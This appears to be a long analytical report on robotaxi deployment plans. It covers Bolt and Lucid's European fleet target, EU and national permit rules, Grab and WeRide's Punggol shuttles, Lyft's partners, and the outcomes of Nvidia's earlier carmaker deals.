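The companies' release is worded more cautiously than much of the coverage. Lucid (2026) wrote that Bolt "aims to deploy" the cars, but in *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe*, Browning (2026) wrote that Bolt had "agreed to deploy" them. Holloway (2026) reported in *Lucid shares jump on Bolt robotaxi deal, but gaps remain* that the deal included no firm order.

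Bolt and Lucid will develop the vehicle together. Bolt sets the requirements for the vehicle, software, safety and passenger experience, and builds the depots and operating systems. It also "intends to own and operate the fleet", according to Claims Journal's *Lucid, Bolt Team up to Deploy 25,000 Robotaxis Across Europe* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Bolt would therefore have to pay for the cars or find lenders and leasing companies to do so.

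Lucid has aimed for a starting price just under $50,000 for its Midsize cars. At $50,000 each, 25,000 cars would cost $1.25 billion, not including the extra sensors and the backup steering and brakes. That is a large sum for Bolt, whose revenue is roughly €2 billion a year, though the company would not have to spend it all at once.

Nobody has said how many years Bolt would take to receive the Lucid cars. The only related date is 2035, by which Bolt wants 100,000 autonomous vehicles on its platform. The Lucids would make up a quarter of that total.

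Uber's agreement with Lucid shows how Bolt's target could become firmer. Lucid (2025) announced in July 2025 that Uber "aims to deploy" at least 20,000 cars over six years, using the same verb as Bolt's target but adding a set period. By April 2026 the figure had risen to 35,000 and Uber had committed to invest $500 million in Lucid, according to O'Melveny (2026), the law firm that advised Lucid. Bolt has not announced an investment in Lucid.

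### Whether Lucid can build them

Lucid delivered about 16,000 cars in 2025. The Uber and Bolt plans add up to 60,000 cars, nearly four years of deliveries at that rate, and Lucid also has private customers to supply.

If Lucid delivered Bolt's cars evenly from 2028 to 2035, it would need to build about 3,100 a year. It designed its Arizona plant for up to 90,000 cars a year and is adding a plant in Saudi Arabia, so factory space is not the main problem.

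Lucid's finances are a bigger worry. The company lost more than $2 billion in each of the three years to 2025 and depends on its majority owner, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It needs the cheaper Midsize cars to sell well to private buyers, because the robotaxis alone would not use enough of a factory's capacity. If private sales disappoint, Lucid will have to recover more of the platform's cost from each robotaxi.

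In October 2025, Lucid's Midsize cars were due to start launching in late 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Lucid Plans To Beat Tesla At Self-Driving Cars*. Lucid has since moved the first of them, the Cosmos, to 2027. A delay of some months does little harm to a fleet with no deadline, but it makes the Madrid programme less likely to start with the car Bolt eventually wants to use.

The robotaxi shares some engineering with Lucid's other planned cars. In October 2025, Lucid announced that it would put Nvidia's Thor computers in future Midsize cars for private buyers and eventually offer Level 4 driving in them (Lucid, 2025). The Uber robotaxis also use Thor, but with Nuro's software. Lucid can share the work on wiring, cooling and backup power across all these cars, while Bolt and Nvidia still have to prove their own driving software.

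### What happens in Madrid

Bolt's cars in Madrid will not carry passengers at first. Lambert describes a programme that collects data for developing and validating the software, and even this needs approval. El Español's *Bolt entra en la guerra del taxi autónomo en Madrid* (2026) instead reports that Bolt will launch its service there in 2027. Economía Digital's *Bolt entra en la batalla de los robotaxis en Madrid* (2026) is closer to Lambert's account, reporting that a European programme will begin in the city in 2027.

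Bolt already has a great deal of data, but records from a ride-hailing app mostly show where cars went and how fast. Bolt can use them to choose a service area and predict demand, but not to train a model to recognise a moped squeezing between two buses. For that, it first needs to collect recordings from cameras, radar and lidar, preferably mounted in the same positions as on the robotaxi.

After that, the work would normally go through these stages:

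1. **Recording.** Trained drivers cover the city at different hours and in different weather. Engineers pick out the situations that the existing software handles badly.
2. **Shadow driving.** The software plans a path while a person drives, but does not control the car. Developers compare the two and retrain the model where it would have made a mistake.
3. **Supervised driving.** The software drives and a safety operator takes over when necessary. The developers replay each intervention in simulation to see whether the car would have hit something.
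4. **Validation.** Bolt, Lucid and Nvidia settle on one version of the software and assemble evidence that it is safe enough, for which Nvidia offers its Halos SAFE framework.
5. **Supervised passengers.** Customers ride with an operator on board, and the company tests pick-ups, complaints and remote support.
6. **Driverless operation.** The operator leaves the car, usually on empty trips first and then with passengers.

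Collecting data is several stages away from carrying passengers without a human driver, and a company can get stuck at any stage. Bolt has not given a date for any stage after the first.

The size of the Madrid fleet is also unknown, but a rough calculation shows why road driving alone will not be enough to show that the software is safe. Twenty cars each driving 150 kilometres a day would cover 3,000 kilometres a day. They would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without an injury crash, which would take about 1,000 days, to give 95% confidence that the software causes fewer than one such crash per million kilometres.

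Simulation and driving elsewhere can each fill part of the gap. Uber's planned 28-city fleet, part of it in Europe, will also use Nvidia's driving software. If that goes well, Bolt will start with software already used to carry passengers, but it will also face a larger competitor using much the same software.

It seems possible that Bolt will carry paying passengers in Madrid in 2028 with an operator on board, and offer driverless rides a year or more after that. Waymo, which has far more experience, is allowing about two years between its first Tokyo test drives and a commercial service there.

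According to Potter, Bolt will expand next to Germany, once the first phase in Madrid has worked. Lambert also names France. Waymo is already testing in Munich and plans to launch in Germany in late 2027, so it may be selling rides there while Bolt is still gathering data in Spain.

### EU type approval and the 1,500-car limit

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the European Union, a national authority has to approve its design, and that approval is valid in every member state. In 2022 the EU added rules for cars that drive themselves without a person in charge (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426), covering robotaxis in a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes and automated parking.

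The manufacturer must show how the system behaves in ordinary traffic, in dangerous situations and after a failure, when the car must bring itself to a safe stop. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, checks its evidence and runs its own tests on a track and on the road. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must report serious safety incidents. A change to the driving software can require a new check.

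This could suit Bolt well. It offers rides in 23 EU countries, according to Auto World Dergisi's *Stellantis and Bolt Partner to Advance Large-Scale Deployment of Driverless Mobility*, and one approved Lucid model could in principle operate in all of them.

But the EU opened this route only for small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. At that rate, 25,000 Lucids of a single type would take almost 17 years to register. Even the slow schedule of 3,100 a year from 2028 to 2035 is about twice the limit. Bolt could register more than one type, or use national approvals for part of the fleet, but the plan depends on the EU raising or removing the cap for robotaxis. The European Commission said in March 2025 that it wanted to do this in stages, starting with automated parking.

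### Permits in Spain and Germany

EU approval covers the car. Each country still decides where it may drive without a person and who may sell rides in it.

Spain's traffic authority, the DGT, has run a national programme for testing automated vehicles since July 2025. It has three phases, from early prototypes to vehicles almost ready for service. Bolt would hardly need a permit under this programme to collect data with a person driving a normal car, so it probably intends to let the software drive under supervision at some point in the first phase, or to use prototypes that lack ordinary approval.

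A test permit does not allow a company to sell rides. Madrid's regional government regulates local ride-hailing, and Jevgeni Kabanov, Bolt's president and head of autonomous driving, praised the region for "pioneering a structured framework for commercial autonomous mobility". His enthusiasm helps explain why Bolt chose Madrid, but Bolt still has to obtain the permits. Browning reported that WeRide and Uber had secured Spain's first national Level 4 permit by mid-September, which puts them ahead of Bolt.

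Germany has had a law for driverless cars in regular service since 2021, and it sets out the steps more clearly:

1. **Vehicle permit.** The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) approves the vehicle and its automated driving system. An EU approval should make this step easier.
2. **Operating area.** The authority responsible in each state approves the streets where the cars will run. Permission for Munich does not extend to Hamburg.
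3. **Registration and supervision.** The owner registers and insures each car and appoints a technical supervisor. This person does not watch the road continuously but must be able to switch off the driving system remotely and to approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes when it is stuck.
4. **Passenger licence.** The company also needs permission under German passenger-transport law to charge fares.

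A company can begin much sooner with a safety driver, because testing has its own permit. Bolt would still have to repeat the second step in every German city it enters, so putting 25,000 cars in "major European cities" would require a lot of paperwork.

### Stellantis and Pony.ai

Besides its plans with Lucid and Nvidia, Bolt agreed in December 2025 to "jointly explore" Level 4 vehicles for Europe with Stellantis, the owner of Peugeot, Fiat and Opel. Stellantis offers two of its "AV-Ready" designs, the eK0 medium-sized van and the STLA Small platform for small cars. The partners planned to start trials in 2026 and then move from prototypes to pilot fleets, with a first production target of 2029, according to Dealerfloor's *Stellantis and Bolt join forces for autonomous vehicles*.

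In June 2026 a third company, the Chinese developer Pony.ai, joined them and put its driving technology in a midsize van for a test programme in Luxembourg. The headline of Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, also lists Stellantis and Bolt in October, and the summary beneath it adds the Métropole du Grand Paris, the authority for greater Paris. A project there would fit Bolt's interest in France.

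| | Lucid programme | Stellantis programme |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement announced | September 2026 | December 2025 |
| Vehicles | Midsize platform | Medium-sized van and small-car platform |
| Driving software | Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack | Pony.ai in the Luxembourg tests |
| Number | At least 25,000 (target) | None |
| First road work | Madrid, 2027 | Luxembourg, announced June 2026 |
| Production for the fleet | No date | From 2029 (target) |

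Bolt could combine the two programmes, since it wants to put Alpamayo Stack in vehicles from several manufacturers and Stellantis already works with Nvidia on Hyperion. Bolt would then have only one set of driving software to maintain, but keeping two would let it compare them and give it some protection if either supplier raised its prices or fell behind.

Bolt's suppliers are also pursuing robotaxis with its rival Uber. Stellantis is in talks with Uber and Wayve. Pony.ai, whose software Bolt is testing in Luxembourg, already carries passengers on Uber's app in Zagreb, where it launched rides in August with Uber and the Croatian company Verne. According to Browning, the launch made Zagreb the first European city with fully autonomous rides for the general public.

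### Who should hold the driving data

Bolt's case for a European operator rests largely on data. In September, its founder and chief executive, Markus Villig, argued that a driverless service, including its data, has to be designed as a whole and for European conditions, according to Browning. Bolt can gather data from many countries because it operates in more than 850 cities, with both a car-sharing fleet and drivers who use its app.

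Bolt has good reasons to keep this data. Recordings of streets contain faces and number plates, which EU privacy law protects, and European regulators can enforce that law more easily against a company based in the EU. Keeping the data also gives Bolt bargaining power. If Nvidia alone held the recordings from Madrid, Bolt would find it hard to switch software suppliers, because the new one would have to start collecting from scratch.

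Bolt is European, but it depends on non-European firms for everything except the service and the data. Nvidia and Lucid are American, and Pony.ai is Chinese. Bolt may also have to share the data, since the March plan was to combine its fleet data with Nvidia's models and computing infrastructure, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Even if Bolt keeps its recordings from Madrid, Nvidia may be able to sell Uber a model trained on them. That depends on the contract, and neither company has published the terms.

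## Grab and Lyft

Grab and Lyft are less committed to Nvidia's platform than Bolt, which has named a carmaker and chosen its driving software. Grab offers rides, food delivery and payments across South-East Asia, and Lyft is Uber's main American rival. Both already offer rides in automated vehicles, but other companies build those vehicles and choose their electronics.

Grab and Lyft do not make cars or driving software, so "adopting" Hyperion has to mean something looser for them than for BYD or Nissan. A ride-hailing company could require the design in the vehicles it buys, or run vehicles that a developer has already built on it. It could also list a developer's cars in its app, in which case it has little reason to care which computer they use. Grab runs vehicles from WeRide, a developer that uses Hyperion. Lyft says it will use the design for future fleets, and for now it lists other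 companies' cars.

### WeRide's GXR

The GXR has five seats, a chassis from Geely's Farizon unit and WeRide's own driving software. In September 2026 Nvidia said that it was based on Hyperion and Thor, and that WeRide "plans to bring" it to South-East Asia through the partnership with Grab.

But GXRs had been in Singapore for a year by then. In September 2025, Grab (2025) announced that the GXR and WeRide's eight-seat Robobus had passed the country's first safety test. Either the cars in Singapore have an older computer than the one Nvidia was describing, or Nvidia meant an expansion to other countries. If the computers are older, Grab's service is evidence about WeRide's software but not about Hyperion.

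The target for the new GXR was 2,000 deliveries by the third quarter of 2026. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), its third-quarter filing, gives a total of more than 2,300 robotaxis across all models on 31 October, 26% more than a quarter earlier. If WeRide had met the target, nearly nine in ten of these would be new GXRs. This seems unlikely, because the fleet grew by only about 475 cars in the latest quarter and WeRide had robotaxis in several countries before the deliveries were due.

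Grab operates the Singapore service itself, as WeRide's partners abroad usually do. WeRide's robotaxi revenue passed 100 million yuan (about $15 million) in the third quarter, and more than 90% of it came from outside China.

In 2025 Grab also agreed to invest in three developers: WeRide; May Mobility, the American company whose minivans Lyft offers in Atlanta; and Vay, a German company whose staff drive cars remotely. It also tried out an automated staff shuttle with the South Korean developer Autonomous A2Z. Nvidia's September survey includes WeRide and May Mobility but not Vay or A2Z, so Grab has not worked only with Nvidia's partners.

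### The shuttles in Punggol

Grab's Ai.R service runs in Punggol, a residential district in north-east Singapore. S&P Global lists a fleet of ten GXRs and one Robobus, which began tests in mid-October 2025 with a safety operator in each vehicle. The service opened to the public on 1 April 2026, after carrying more than 1,000 early riders, according to Grab (2026).

Grab and WeRide's autonomous service in Punggol, Singapore, works more like a small bus line than a taxi. According to Alvinology's *Grab and WeRide Launch Singapore's First Autonomous Public Ride Service in Punggol* (2026), passengers reserve seats on two fixed routes or a 20-minute "Mini Route". The service runs on weekdays from 9.30 a.m. to 5.30 p.m., which excludes most of the commute.

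More than 11,500 people had used shuttles run by Grab or its rival ComfortDelGro by 12 July, according to *Service Enhancements to Autonomous Shuttle Services in Punggol* (2026), a release from Singapore's transport regulator, the Land Transport Authority (LTA). In the LTA's July survey of about 900 passengers, 99% said they felt safe and would recommend the ride. These passengers had chosen to try a free automated shuttle, so this result is weak evidence of what other people in Punggol think. Almost 60% of those surveyed wanted to choose where they got on and off.

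Grab's answer is an on-demand service, in which a car drives directly between any two existing stops. Grab had planned to start charging fares around the middle of 2026. By July, it planned to open the on-demand service to the public in the fourth quarter, with commercial fares, according to CNA's *Grab to pilot on-demand autonomous vehicle service in Punggol* (2026). The fixed routes will stay free.

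A near-accident in early November made that date harder to meet. A Grab vehicle testing a new route for the on-demand service turned left on a green light. The pedestrian light was also green, and a girl stepped off the kerb in front of the car. According to the LTA's preliminary account, reported in *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026), the car had detected the girl and the woman with her and was tracking both, but they had been standing still. It braked and steered away when the girl moved, and the safety operator then took over. The LTA told Grab to stop testing at such junctions until the investigation was finished.

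According to this account, the sensors worked. It is harder to say whether a car should start a turn while a child with a green light is waiting at the kerb. Many careful drivers would stop and let her cross. The LTA said it would review whether to change the car's response in such situations. Any change would be to WeRide's software, because Nvidia's hardware does not determine when the car gives way.

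### What the accident record covers

On 4 December the LTA published its first quarterly report on automated vehicles. The vehicles covered almost 200,000 km and provided 35,600 passenger rides from January to September with no accidents, according to *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (Wong, 2026). Grab's vehicles drove 123,000 km of this and ComfortDelGro's drove 54,500 km. If Grab still had 11 vehicles, each averaged about 41 km a day, which is very little for a taxi.

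The phrase "no accidents" needs explaining because a ComfortDelGro vehicle hit a road divider in Punggol on 17 January. BritCham's *ComfortDelGro serves over 1,500 riders in Punggol autonomous vehicle trial* reports that the safety operator caused the collision while reacting to what looked like an object on the road. The LTA presumably left it out because a person was steering. The LTA's report also covers seven incidents since July, none of which caused injuries or deaths. According to Lim (2026) in *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report*, the authorities considered two of them breaches of traffic rules.

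Even taken at face value, 123,000 km without an accident is a short record. By the same calculation as for Wayve, we can be 95% confident only that Grab's vehicles have fewer than one accident per 41,000 km. A trained person was also ready to correct the software, so the accident rate without that person could be much higher.

### Singapore's permits

Singapore lets companies add passengers, then fares and then driverless operation, with checks along the way:

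1. **First milestone test.** The vehicle shows that it can drive safely in a limited test area before it goes on public roads. The GXR and the Robobus passed in 2025. Slides from the LTA in 2020, which SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme, published, list two further tests, one for denser and more complex surroundings and one for removing the safety operator.
2. **Trials on the route.** The vehicle learns the actual streets with a safety operator and no public passengers. Grab reached this stage in October 2025.
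3. **Passengers.** The company must pass a readiness assessment before it carries the public. It also has to submit plans for the safety operator's role, for when that person must take over, and for what happens after an incident, according to the Ministry of Transport's *Strengthening Safety and Handover Protocols for Deployment of Self-Driving Shuttle Buses* (2026).
4. **Fares.** The service opens fully and the company may charge. Safety operators still have to be on board at all times, according to LTA's *New Autonomous Shuttle Services to be Progressively Deployed in Punggol*.
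5. **Driverless operation.** The company has to meet further requirements before the safety operator can leave.

In May a member of parliament asked whether the readiness assessment had specific, quantifiable standards. Jeffrey Siow, the acting transport minister, replied that vehicles had to cover "sufficient distance" on the route without the safety operator stepping in, and handle the traffic situations in their permitted area. The reply, in the Ministry of Transport's *LTA's Quantifiable Safety Metrics and AV Standards Governing AI Decision-Making* (2026), gives no threshold for either, so outsiders can't tell whether Grab is months or years from driverless operation. The LTA may have good reasons to keep some discretion.

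Singapore's technical guidelines for automated vehicles date from 2021, before most developers moved to large learned driving models, and the government is reviewing them.

### Grab's drivers

Grab presents automation as a source of new work for its drivers, who can retrain as safety operators in the vehicles or as remote operators monitoring the vehicles from a control centre. Safety operators have to learn to drive a car with the steering wheel on the left, in a country where it is normally on the right, and to report how the software behaves, according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026).

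So far the claim is true but not very informative. Wong reports that automated vehicles in Singapore have created 150 jobs. With 35,600 rides in nine months, that is little more than one ride per worker per working day. Some of the jobs are probably in deliveries or street cleaning, and some were presumably created after January, but no company could run a taxi business at close to that ratio. Many of these jobs exist because the software still needs supervision, and the in-car jobs will end when the cars no longer carry safety operators.

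Drivers have some time to adjust, though. Michael Huang, who runs ComfortDelGro's taxi and ride-hailing business in Singapore, says automated vehicles still cost too much for large-scale commercial use. Grab also wants a mixed fleet, with human drivers covering the places and hours that automated cars can't. This should protect drivers' income while the automated fleet is small, but it is much less clear what will happen to fares and bonuses once the fleet is large.

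### Lyft's one paragraph on Hyperion

In its own statement on 16 March, Lyft said it wanted Nvidia's processors and software to run its prediction models faster, match riders with drivers more cheaply and find errors in its maps (Lyft, 2026). Most of the statement has nothing to do with driverless cars. Siddharth Patil, the Lyft executive quoted in it, talked about matching and mapping and mentioned the "autonomous future" only at the end.

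Lyft wrote that it "plans to leverage" Hyperion as a reference architecture for future fleets, but did not name a vehicle, supplier, city or date. Nvidia used almost the same wording in September. The plan probably means that Lyft will ask carmakers and developers for vehicles that follow the design, which costs Lyft nothing until it orders cars.

### May Mobility in Atlanta

Lyft's one service with Nvidia technology began six months before the March announcement. On 10 September 2025, Lyft and the Michigan-based developer May Mobility started a pilot in Midtown Atlanta with hybrid Toyota Sienna minivans (Lyft's *A New Chapter for Rideshare* (2025)). TTNews reported that a small number of vans would cover about seven square miles (18 km²) at ordinary Lyft prices, from the morning rush hour into the afternoon on weekdays and on some weekend evenings. A safety driver sat in each van.

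May Mobility's software uses Multi-Policy Decision Making, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The software compares a few possible actions, such as staying in the lane, slowing down or overtaking. For each one, it simulates the next few seconds several times, varying how other road users behave, and then picks the action with the best average score. Suppose overtaking a cyclist earns 3 points for saving time but loses 100 points if the van gets too close, which happens in one simulation out of 20. Overtaking then averages 3 − 100/20 = −2 points. Waiting behind the cyclist scores 0, so the van waits.

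An engineer can look up which option was chosen and why. This is harder with a single network like Wayve's. The method still depends on the simulated cyclists behaving like real ones and on the penalties being sensible.

Nvidia says the vans were still on Lyft's network a year after the launch and describes them as "powered by NVIDIA DRIVE". DRIVE is Nvidia's name for its whole family of car products, so the vans don't necessarily have Thor chips or Hyperion's sensor layout. Lyft had planned to add vehicles and extend hours. Keeping a small fleet in service for a year is a modest success, but it doesn't show that May Mobility can operate without safety drivers. Nvidia gave no figures for rides, takeovers or crashes.

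Competition in Atlanta has become tougher. Uber already offered Waymo's cars there when Lyft's pilot began. In November 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, started driving its four-passenger vehicle, which has no steering wheel or driver's seat, in the city. It does not yet offer public rides there, according to CBS News' *Zoox brings robotaxis to Atlanta, with public rides still to come*. Zoox also uses Nvidia computers.

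### Waymo and Lyft's other suppliers

Lyft's most advanced service has no announced connection with Hyperion. On 9 September 2026, Lyft began offering Waymo's cars in Nashville, the first city where people can call a Waymo in the Lyft app (Tamburin and Muller, 2026, *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville*). The rides are fully autonomous (Moon, 2026, *Lyft is now offering Waymo rides in Nashville*). Lyft's Flexdrive subsidiary looks after the Nashville cars.

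The table lists these services alongside Lyft's other plans and Grab's work with WeRide. *Lyft and May Mobility launch robotaxis in Atlanta*, a 2025 press report, describes the Mobileye and Baidu plans, which may have changed since.

| App | Developer | Place | Link to Nvidia | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab | WeRide | Punggol | Hyperion-based GXR planned for the region | Free rides with safety operators |
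| Lyft | May Mobility | Atlanta | Nvidia DRIVE | Pilot launched with safety drivers; still running in September 2026 |
| Lyft | Waymo | Nashville | None announced | Driverless rides since September 2026 |
| Lyft | Mobileye | Dallas | None announced | Planned for "as soon as 2026" |
| Lyft | Baidu | Europe | None announced | Planned for 2026 |
| Lyft | Not named | Not named | Hyperion as reference design | No vehicle or date |

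Lyft has reason to work with several partners. Its service with Motional ended in 2024, and Argo AI, its partner in Austin and Miami, closed in 2022.

### What a common design does for an app

Lyft wants a network that mixes its own fleets, partners' cars and, eventually, privately owned driverless cars. If most of them had the same computers and sensors, a depot could stock one set of spare parts and train its mechanics once. Lyft could also compare two developers' software on similar cars. A developer's failure would be less damaging, because another developer could at least try to put its own software in the cars. When Argo AI closed, its cars were of no use to Lyft without Argo's software.

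Grab could have a similar problem with WeRide. 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) calculates that WeRide's cash and similar assets fell by about 2.5 billion yuan in nine months, to 4.7 billion. At that rate the money would last 17 months, but WeRide's finance chief says it will last more than four years. That would require spending to fall sharply or revenue to keep rising fast. Grab would be sensible to have a replacement in mind.

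Pony.ai is an obvious candidate. It already supplies ComfortDelGro's vehicles in Punggol, and Nvidia says Pony.ai built its newest driving computer with Hyperion and Thor. But even if the hardware matched, Pony.ai would have to adapt its software to the GXR's steering, brakes and sensor positions. It would probably also have to show the LTA again that the car could cover enough distance without help. A common design might save Grab some months when changing supplier, but the change would still take time.

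The design is also open to everyone. If Grab can use it to replace WeRide with Pony.ai, ComfortDelGro can use it to make the opposite switch, so neither gains an advantage over the other.

The more serious objection is that a developer with its own app may not need Grab or Lyft at all. Waymo sells rides directly in many cities and uses several different partners where it wants help. Fortune (2025) reported that when Waymo announced the Nashville deal, it was already working with Uber in Austin and Atlanta and planning to use the fleet company Moove in Miami and the car-rental company Avis in Dallas. Moove and Avis can look after the cars, so Waymo may not need Lyft for that either. Bank of America analysts downgraded Lyft's shares in 2025, partly because they expected it to lose customers to Waymo, according to Georgia CEO's *Lyft and May Mobility Launch Robotaxis in Atlanta* (2025).

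WeRide, too, works with more than one ride-hailing firm. It will start shuttle rides on Sentosa, a resort island in Singapore, with the rival app Tada in early 2027, and it supplies cars to Uber in the Middle East. Hyperion allows this, and if anything, its common design makes it easier for a developer to get cars from several manufacturers and sell rides wherever it likes.

The apps can offer robotaxi developers passengers, and human drivers for busy hours. Suppose a district needs 1,000 rides an hour in the evening rush and 300 at other times, and each car can complete two an hour. A developer working alone needs 500 cars to serve everyone, and 350 of them sit idle for most of the day. If it works through an app with human drivers, it can buy 150 cars, keep them all busy and leave the extra rush-hour rides to those drivers. The advantage shrinks as robotaxis get cheaper, because idle cars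 then cost less.

Grab is in a safer position than Lyft for now. WeRide's business abroad depends on local partners paying for cars, and Grab has customers, drivers and a stake in WeRide. Lyft's best supplier is Waymo, which has Alphabet's money and its own app. To depend less on Waymo, Lyft would need driverless cars that it controls. Hyperion could help with that, but Lyft has yet to say who will build the cars and whose software will drive them.

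## What came of Nvidia's earlier deals with carmakers

Nvidia has been announcing self-driving deals with carmakers since at least 2017. In most of the four deals below, its chips reached production cars, but no Level 3 or Level 4 car from any of them has gone on sale yet.

| Deal | Promise | Nvidia hardware in production | Automation delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audi A8, 2017 | Level 3 in traffic jams, within months | Yes | Driver assistance |
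| Later Audis, 2017 | "Advanced AI cars" from 2020, which Nvidia's chief executive called Level 4 | None known from this part of the deal | No Level 4 car in 2020 |
| Mercedes-Benz, 2020 | Next-generation fleet from 2024, with Levels 2 and 3, and parking up to Level 4 | Yes, starting with the CLA | Level 2++ |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2022 | All new vehicles from 2025, no level named | Unconfirmed; Nvidia now gives 2026 | Unconfirmed |
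| Lucid, 2022 | New features by software update, no level named | Yes, already in cars at the time | Level 2 |

### Audi and the Level 3 car that never drove itself

At the CES trade show in January 2017, Nvidia and Audi announced that they would put "advanced AI cars" on the road from 2020. They did not specify a level of automation in their release, reprinted by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance as *NVIDIA, AUDI Partner to Put World's Most Advanced AI Car on Road* (2017), but Jensen Huang promised Level 4 on stage (NDTV, 2017). Huang also went further than the written agreement in March 2026, when he presented Hyundai as a robotaxi partner.

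Visitors to the show could ride in the back of an Audi Q7 with nobody behind the wheel. A neural network called PilotNet drove the car around a course that included a simulated construction zone. This was impressive for 2017, but a short closed course has very few of the situations found on public roads. Audi did not have a Level 4 car on sale in 2020.

In the same release, the companies made a shorter-term promise that Audi's next A8 saloon would be the world's first Level 3 car, with a function called Traffic Jam Pilot. Motor Authority says the system was for stop-and-go traffic on divided highways at up to 37 mph (60 km/h), and that Audi would switch it on only in countries that allowed it.

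The Audi A8 went on sale with an Nvidia chip, the Tegra K1, in its driver-assistance computer. The Tegra worked alongside processors from three other suppliers and handled tasks such as detecting pedestrians and recognising lanes, according to Electrek. But Audi never activated Level 3. Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020) reports that Audi confirmed in May 2020 that the A8 would not get it, and blamed the lack of a legal framework and the age of the model.

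A month later, in June 2020, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for Level 3 cars, also with a limit of 60 km/h. By then Audi had too little time to make the system comply before the A8's facelift in 2021. Nvidia's chip had nothing to do with the failure.

### Mercedes-Benz and the address-to-address promise

In 2020 Mercedes-Benz planned to make an Nvidia computer standard across its next generation of cars, starting in 2024. The main feature would be automated driving on regular routes "from address to address". The two companies planned to develop software for Level 2 and 3 driving, and for automated parking up to Level 4.

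Mercedes-Benz has delivered the main feature, but a person has to supervise it. In January 2026 Huang said the CLA saloon would be the first production car with Nvidia's complete driving software. Electrek reported that the launch was planned for the first quarter of 2026 in the United States, the second quarter in Europe and later in the year in Asia. The full system therefore arrived about two years after the original date, and in one model first rather than across the fleet.

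Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz did not say in 2020 what level of automation the address-to-address feature would have, so they can fairly claim to have built what they described. But the announcement also mentioned Level 3, so most readers would have expected more.

Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 system for the S-Class and EQS, but it predates the Nvidia programme, which began in 2024. The system let drivers look away from the road on motorways at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). Mercedes dropped it in Europe in 2026 because of high development costs and an expensive lidar, according to *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* (Anderson, 2026). European buyers of a new Mercedes can now get driver assistance on far more roads than before, but they have to watch the road whenever they use it.

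Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia extended their partnership on 16 October 2026. Nvidia is to supply Hyperion, the Alpamayo Stack driving software and a parallel safety system, and the companies' aims include Level 4 "robolimousines". *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (Nordqvist, 2026) found no launch date, financial terms or regulatory approval in the announcement. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) reports that the companies named no models.

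Their stated goal is "safe highly automated driving in the next decade", which could mean within ten years or in the 2030s. Either reading is much looser than "starting in 2024", and the companies may have learned from missing that date.

Reports also differ on whether Level 3 is still part of Mercedes-Benz's plan. Potter includes it, while Anderson thinks the company will go straight from Level 2++ to Level 4. Skipping Level 3 would make sense if the main obstacle was cost, because buyers may not pay much for a system that works only in slow motorway traffic.

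### Jaguar Land Rover's moving date

Jaguar Land Rover (2022) made the broadest promise of the four. It said it would build all its new vehicles on Nvidia's platform from 2025, with Hyperion, the Orin chip and Nvidia's driving software. It promised automated driving and parking but didn't specify a level of automation, so the promise can't be judged against one.

Jaguar Land Rover seems to have missed the original start date for its deal with Nvidia. Nvidia's partner page now lists a 2026 start, still with the Orin chip, which Nvidia has replaced with Thor in its newest designs. The page refers to DRIVE AGX, the in-car computer, and no longer mentions Hyperion. Jaguar Land Rover may have narrowed the deal to the computer, or Nvidia may just have updated its product names.

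The Range Rover Electric is an obvious candidate for the first car under the deal, though nobody has confirmed that it has an Nvidia chip. Jaguar Land Rover launched it in September 2026, about two years later than planned (Walford, 2026, *Jaguar Land Rover Range Rover Electric 1st BEV SUV with Bentley Pricing*). The first customers should receive their cars before the end of the year (Yap, 2026, *First deliveries of Range Rover Electric to start before end of 2026*).

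A chip supplier can do little about this kind of delay. If a carmaker postpones a car for two years, the driving computer is delayed too, and may be a generation old by the time the car goes on sale.

### Lucid and the deals that worked

Lucid did what it had promised, partly because it had promised little. In March 2022 it said that its driver-assistance system, DreamDrive Pro, already ran on Nvidia hardware in every Air saloon it delivered. It said software updates would add features but gave no details of them, according to InsideEVs' *Lucid, BYD Choose NVIDIA's Drive Hyperion AV Platform For Their EVs*. In 2025 an update added hands-free motorway driving, which is still Level 2.

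Several Chinese carmakers also sold cars with Nvidia's chips. BYD sells cars with Orin, as it said in 2022 that it would. Nio and Xpeng, which were also on Nvidia's customer list that year, used its chips before designing their own. Considering only Audi, Mercedes-Benz and Jaguar Land Rover would make Nvidia's record with hardware look worse than it is.

Nvidia's own hardware plans have held up fairly well. In March 2022 it promised Hyperion 9, a design for cars shipping from 2026, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Enters Production With DRIVE Orin* (2022). Six months later Nvidia cancelled Atlan, the computer planned for it, in favour of Thor. The design still came out in time, as Hyperion 10, with almost the same sensors. The 2022 plan had 14 cameras, nine radars, three lidars and 20 ultrasonic sensors, compared with 12 ultrasonic sensors in Hyperion 10.

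The four main deals are too few and too different to yield a meaningful success rate. Still, when a carmaker announces a Level 4 programme on Nvidia's platform, the safest forecast is that its car will use an Nvidia chip, arrive a year or two late and need a driver to supervise it. A carmaker deserves more confidence if it names a model and a date when that model will no longer need supervision, although Audi named both for the A8 and still missed its goal.

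### The $11 billion pipeline

In March 2022 Nvidia valued its automotive "design win pipeline" at more than $11 billion over the next six years, up from $8 billion the previous April. A design win is a carmaker's decision to use a chip in a future model. The pipeline is therefore a sales forecast that depends on whether the carmaker launches the model and how many people buy it. WM Motor, one of the customers Nvidia listed at the time, entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2023.

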